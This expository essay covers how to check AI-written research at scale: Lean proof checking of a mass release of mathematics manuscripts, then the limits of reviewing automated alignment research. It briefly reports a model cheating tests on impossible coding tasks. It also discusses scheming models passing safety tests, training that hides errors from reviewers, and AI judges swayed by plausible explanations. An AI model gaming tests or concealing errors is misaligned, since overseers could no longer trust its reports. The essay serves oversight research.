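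### Sound analyses and misleading reports

Selective reporting differs from plain error. The claim that the fare cut raised bus use by 6 trips a month was wrong, and anyone who looked for a comparison group could see why. A selectively reported result may contain no mistake. The code runs, the controls are sensible and another person can reproduce the number, but the author has presented one result out of 100 as though it were the only one. Readers can't correct this with a better analysis, as they could an error, because they need the results that the author left out.

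Authors can help by disclosing more about their analyses. Bertran and colleagues want them to publish the exact prompts, code and data, and to show the results of many specifications. Gao and Xiao suggest authors also list the important alternatives they considered and explain why they rejected them. An author who used agents should also report which model the agents ran on and how many analyses they completed, including those in abandoned sessions.

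A written list of choices will usually be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues use the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in the code but not in the text. They note that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the fixed list of categories. Anyone who varies only the choices on a standard list will therefore tend to underestimate how much the results could differ.

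Disclosure also relies on honesty, because an author can delete a session and never mention it. A reader with the data can instead run the alternatives independently, as Gao and Xiao did for ten published studies. One agent listed the choices, another ruled out invalid ones before anyone had calculated an estimate, and a third wrote a program to run a grid of the rest, at a typical cost of $56 per paper. The share of specifications that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of a published result ranged from 0% to 78%. Five of the papers contained an explicit claim of robustness that their own data or output did not support.

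Even wide agreement among specifications doesn't make a flawed design valid. In one of the ten studies, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment had taken place. Since nearly all the supporting analyses shared this fault, the problem was not which specification was selected.

The manager can try a small version of the experiment by giving the same records to three agents. The manager tells one that remote work probably keeps people in their jobs, tells another that it probably doesn't, and tells the third neither. If all three find a similar reduction in departures, the assigned beliefs made little difference. But if all three left out seniority, their agreement is very weak evidence about the effect of remote work. If they disagree, the manager should list the choices they made differently and decide which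 ones make sense before looking at the results again.

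## Checking at scale: mathematics with a proof checker, safety research without one

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) estimated the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

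Refereeing the manuscripts in the usual way would take far more work. If a specialist needed 40 hours for each, all of them would take 28,880 hours, or about a year's work for 16 people. Mathematicians can avoid part of that work because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, but AI safety researchers have no comparable tool.

### What Lean checks

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A theorem as simple as "the sum of two even numbers is even" is enough to show how Lean works.

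1. Someone writes the statement in Lean: for all whole numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even. "Even" needs a definition too, for example that a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k.
2. A person or a model writes the proof. Since a = 2k and b = 2m, it follows that a + b = 2(k + m).
3. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the author had written 2(k − m) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof.
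4. A command lists the axioms, or basic assumptions, that the proof relies on. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard ones. Authors can fill a gap with the word "sorry" and come back to it later, and the list reveals any gap that remains.

The three withdrawn manuscripts had the kind of mistake that the third step catches, and none of them came with Lean code. On its own this is weak evidence for Lean, since more than half of the manuscripts had no code and a single error caused all three withdrawals. The better reason to trust the kernel is that it checks every step, regardless of how well the proof reads.

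The kernel itself can have bugs, and a false proof could exploit one. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding these bugs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof with more than one. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that its checking method is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, because the same fault is unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers.

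When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with the tool Comparator. The user writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file, and Comparator builds the proof in a sealed-off environment. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a pass guarantees that the code proves the statement in the trusted file, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check.

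### What people still have to check

Comparator can't check whether the trusted file says what its writer meant. The Xena Project gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A straightforward attempt to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean, those include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

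That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author will eventually find out why. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose the author requires positive numbers but accidentally adds the condition that c is no larger than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is always greater than cⁿ, and the proof takes one line. Lean would rightly accept it, and a careless reader could mistake it for a proof of the real theorem.

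A mathematician who knows Lean can probably make this check fairly quickly for most of the statements in the OpenAI release, but some statements rest on a great many definitions. The Xena Project blog describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, with about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable, since most mistakes in the definitions would make such an exact theorem false, but the proof wouldn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

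Readers also need to check which theorem the code proves. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but anyone who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

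Small projects make the same mistake. After reading the Xena Project's advice, the website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* rechecked 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code passed would have thought the original argument was correct.

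They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that solutions can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its result by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and don't say that the paper is wrong, but they argue that a referee still needs to check its written argument.

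They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general, so no program can translate every text perfectly. This limit matters less for any particular paper, since a person can compare the paper with its code, as they did.

### Proved but not yet understood

A mathematician who only wants to use the Navier–Stokes theorem may need only the Lean proof, but one who wants to know why solutions blow up will read the paper, which Lean has not checked. Reading the code instead is rarely practical. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and the Xena Project's author needed to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to run it. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days. Con-leche checks Lean's 2.5-million-line standard library in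 about 100 seconds.

In September 2026, shortly before the OpenAI release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that a solved problem is only a proxy for it. The proxy used to work well because someone who solved a famous problem usually had to develop ideas that others could learn and reuse. It fails when a proof is correct but nobody has absorbed it, much as clear writing is no longer a reliable sign of knowledge when the text comes from a model.

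A campaign group of professional mathematicians reacted more angrily to the release itself, calling it a display of power and urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*). OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and would correct or withdraw faulty papers. The mathematicians who advise the company called the papers "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

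The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Its experimental rules limit each author to five papers and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI. Even with the cap, the public list had reached 1,665 submissions by November, about twice the usual number.

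The cap limits reviewers' workload, and the video is meant to test the author's understanding. But an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, so a good video is weak evidence of understanding. Live questions would be a better test. For example, a reviewer could drop one of the theorem's assumptions and ask which step of the proof fails, and a memorised explanation wouldn't help the author much in answering.

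More Lean code won't solve this problem by itself. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by experts in Lean, supports a large effort to write mathematics in Lean but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Safety research has no kernel

Mathematicians can at least settle whether a properly stated theorem is true by running its proof through a proof checker. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, seldom has that option. For example, no program can check whether a new model is safe to release.

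Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider what would happen if AI agents did most AI safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they imagine a series of models, each helping to study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents wants to deceive anyone.

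Much of the argument depends on tasks that have no clear test of success and that people systematically misjudge. Two examples are deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one, and combining many uncertain results into one probability. Agents that learn from people's judgements on these tasks will learn the mistakes too, and reviewers prone to the same mistakes won't notice them.

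Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an agent's could be harder to find. The first is selection. Suppose an untrained agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can see 80. Training on the reviewers' approval removes 76 of the visible errors and none of the others. The work now has far fewer errors, but reviewers can't see 20 of the 24 that remain, so they can tell little about the total from the low rate of visible errors.

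This example also shows a limit of the argument, since selection concentrates errors where reviewers don't look but doesn't by itself create more of them. Training adds hidden errors only if it rewards something that produces them, such as a persuasive style. Wen and colleagues found such an effect, though in models whose training had hidden most of the evidence.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to checking human work might never look at the file names.

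Another reason is that agents with the same training tend to be wrong together. Suppose ten papers each report that a new model passed a test for scheming. A safe model always passes, while a scheming model passes each test half the time. Starting from even odds, ten independent passes reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, and that if they do, a scheming model would pass every test. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then

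(0.8 × 1/1,024 + 0.2) ÷ (1 + 0.8 × 1/1,024 + 0.2) ≈ 17%

Ten more papers with the same assumption would leave it at about 17%. Even if their experiments and calculations contain no errors, it is a mistake to treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts are a small real example of shared failure, because one wrong sign invalidated three papers.

The other two reasons are that agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and that they may use arguments no person can follow. Mathematicians can accept a 13-million-line proof because the kernel checks it, but reviewers of an incomprehensible safety argument would have only the agent's claim that it is correct.

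### How strong the argument is

Bowkis and colleagues support their five reasons mostly with examples and reasoning. Nobody has yet measured how often expert reviewers miss errors in agents' safety research compared with similar research by people. They cite some bad behaviour in current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. But they concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so the claim is largely a forecast.

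The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one of the sources for the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine. He thinks much of alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results because they can run experiments or use formal methods. Companies also have a strong financial incentive to learn to check AI-written work in those sciences. If they succeed, and if the agents are not scheming, the same methods should work for much of alignment research.

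Carlsmith accepts that evaluation is harder for research that resembles philosophy or forecasting, where people's record is worse. But he is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system that can do alignment research as well as top human experts won't require a major advance in such research. People could also review the work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem, rather than approve every step.

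Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing corrects most scientific errors. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before giving it up. But they worry that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. This is a strong objection to relying on the final test, but a weaker one to relying on tests of the smaller claims behind an assessment. Researchers can safely check whether a lie detector catches lies on a weak model, though that won't show whether it will also work on a much stronger one.

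Stepping in only when a problem appears also has a weakness. A person can usually check a reviewing model's complaint that a paper ignores a confounder, but if the model reports that nothing is missing, there may be nothing to check. How much to trust a clean report therefore depends on the reviewer's record of finding problems.

A reviewer with access to an AI agent can rerun it on altered data, as Zhang and Li did with their gene swaps. Neither side emphasizes this advantage over reviewing human work, where the researcher can't forget an experiment and redo it with the labels reversed. Rerunning the agent helps only when the reviewer knows how the answer should change, which is usually the case for a data analysis but often not for a judgement about risk.

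### Three reviewers who miss the same errors

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and miss them independently, then only 0.1% of errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if half of each reviewer's misses are errors that every reviewer misses, perhaps because they had the same training, then at least 5% of all errors go uncaught no matter how many reviewers are added.

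| Errors left out of 1,000 | Independent misses | Half of the misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| After one reviewer | 100 | 100 |
| After two | 10 | 53 |
| After three | 1 | 50 |
| After four | 0.1 | 50 |

The difference can't be detected from the reviewers' own findings. A standard way to estimate the total number of errors is to multiply the two reviewers' counts and divide by the number of errors both found. In the right-hand column, each reviewer finds 900 errors and about 853 are found by both, so the estimate is 900 × 900 ÷ 853, or about 950. It leaves out the 50 errors that nobody can see, and the reviewers' close agreement makes the result look reassuring.

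The other difficulty is that reviewing analyses can cost far more than producing them. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 for one agent's analysis, so 10,000 analyses would cost $16,800 at that rate. Each takes about 15 minutes, so 1,000 agents working in parallel would finish in two and a half hours. If a person needs four hours to review one carefully, reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 working years. At $100 an hour, that would cost $4 million, nearly 240 times as much as producing the analyses. Three reviewers per analysis would cost $12 million.

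The review time is an assumption, and some analyses would need much less. But cheaper models reduce only the cost of generating an analysis, so the gap between that and the cost of reviewing it will grow unless review gets cheaper too. The obvious way to make review cheaper is to have models do it.

### AI judges and plausible explanations

People often accept a wrong answer from a fluent adviser, and AI judges can be influenced by some of the same things. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each model received a picture, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. For each answer, the researchers changed only the explanation that came with it.

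| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. The judges became more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and on average got no clearly better or worse at telling the two apart. With a plausible explanation attached, a judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation.

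The judges seem to have responded to the content of the explanation, not just to the presence of extra words. Generic text with no support for the answer made them slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much stricter.

The problem barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. If fewer of the answers had been wrong, overall accuracy would have risen. Suppose 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong. At the rates in the table, adding plain justifications would raise the judges' accuracy from 73% to 82%, because they would reject far fewer correct answers, but they would also accept 70 wrong answers instead of 58. Anyone who uses an AI judge to catch errors should therefore ask for its results on wrong answers separately.

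The effect was much larger in the eight open models, most of them small, than in the six commercial ones. Four commercial models rejected fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, by 4 to 13 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more. The test also used pictures, and a written causal analysis may be easier or harder to judge. Even on a set of easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time themselves, persuasive arguments lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

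Telling judges to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, and having them answer the question first increased it by 13%. The conservative instruction added 22.7 percentage points for one model but made another slightly worse, so users need to test it on their own judge.

The experiment also suggests a check that takes little extra work. A judge can give one verdict on the bare answer and, in a separate session, another on the answer with its explanation. If the judge rejects the bare answer but accepts it with the explanation, a person should review the case.

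### Four ways to stretch a reviewer's time

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 AI-written analyses and can pay for about 1,400 hours of expert review, enough for 350 analyses at four hours each.

Random sampling is the simplest use of those hours. If experts read 300 of the 10,000 analyses and find no serious error, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time. Nearly 100 of the analyses could still be bad. This estimate is useful if errors do about equal harm and a few don't matter. It is much less useful if a single bad analysis could cause a disaster, because any particular analysis has only a 3% chance of being sampled. Experts should review analyses that many others depend on, even if they aren't in the sample. The estimate also covers only errors that experts can recognise, so a sample could look clean because the reviewers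 all miss the same kind of error.

Splitting the work into parts can make errors easier to see, as it did when GPT-4o looked for planted flaws one requirement at a time. Programs can do some parts for all 10,000 analyses, such as rerunning the code on the original data and altered data. That leaves people more time to check the design and its assumptions. Lean is the extreme case, where a program checks every step and people need to read only the statement and its definitions.

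Most safety questions don't split so neatly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the parts still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to the model being assessed. Someone also has to put the parts back together, and existing methods don't handle linked uncertainties well. In the ten-paper example, a reviewer could check each paper perfectly and still get the final probability wrong by a factor of about 170.

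Varied reviewers address shared errors directly, because a reviewer who can see errors that the others always miss is more useful than any number of copies of the others. Lean's developers applied this idea when they wrote a second version of con-leche in another programming language. Choosing AI judges from different companies doesn't add enough variety. Cai and colleagues tested 14 judges from five model families, and plausible explanations made 12 of them more accepting. A better mix would include reviewers that work in different ways, such as a model that reads the report, a program that reruns the analysis on altered data, and a person who knows the subject but hasn't seen the explanation.

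Researchers can plant errors on purpose, called seeded errors, to measure what they would have to assume with the other methods. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, they are catching about 80%, give or take 11 points. If they also find 120 real errors, there were probably about 150, and 30 remain. Planted errors can also reveal a blind spot that reviewers share, though that takes more of them. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of 500 planted errors would both miss about 5 of them if their misses were independent, and about 26 if half of each reviewer's misses came from a shared blind spot.

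Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors are as hard to find as the real ones. That is unlikely, because an agent's remaining errors are the ones that got past reviewers in training. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. Errors designed to escape notice are a better test than random slips, but someone still has to know that each one is an error. For mistakes that nobody can recognise yet, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research problems whose answers became known only after the agents were trained.

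With 1,400 hours, the organisation could review 300 randomly chosen analyses mixed with 50 more that contain planted errors. Combined with automatic checks on the rest, this is probably good enough for a routine task, such as sorting customer complaints by likely cause. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release.

The other option is to produce less. STOC's limit of five papers is a crude way to do this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more refined one, in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. For the same 1,400 hours, the organisation could commission 350 analyses and have an expert read every one. When a single bad analysis could do serious harm, that is usually better than commissioning 10,000 and having experts read 3% of them.
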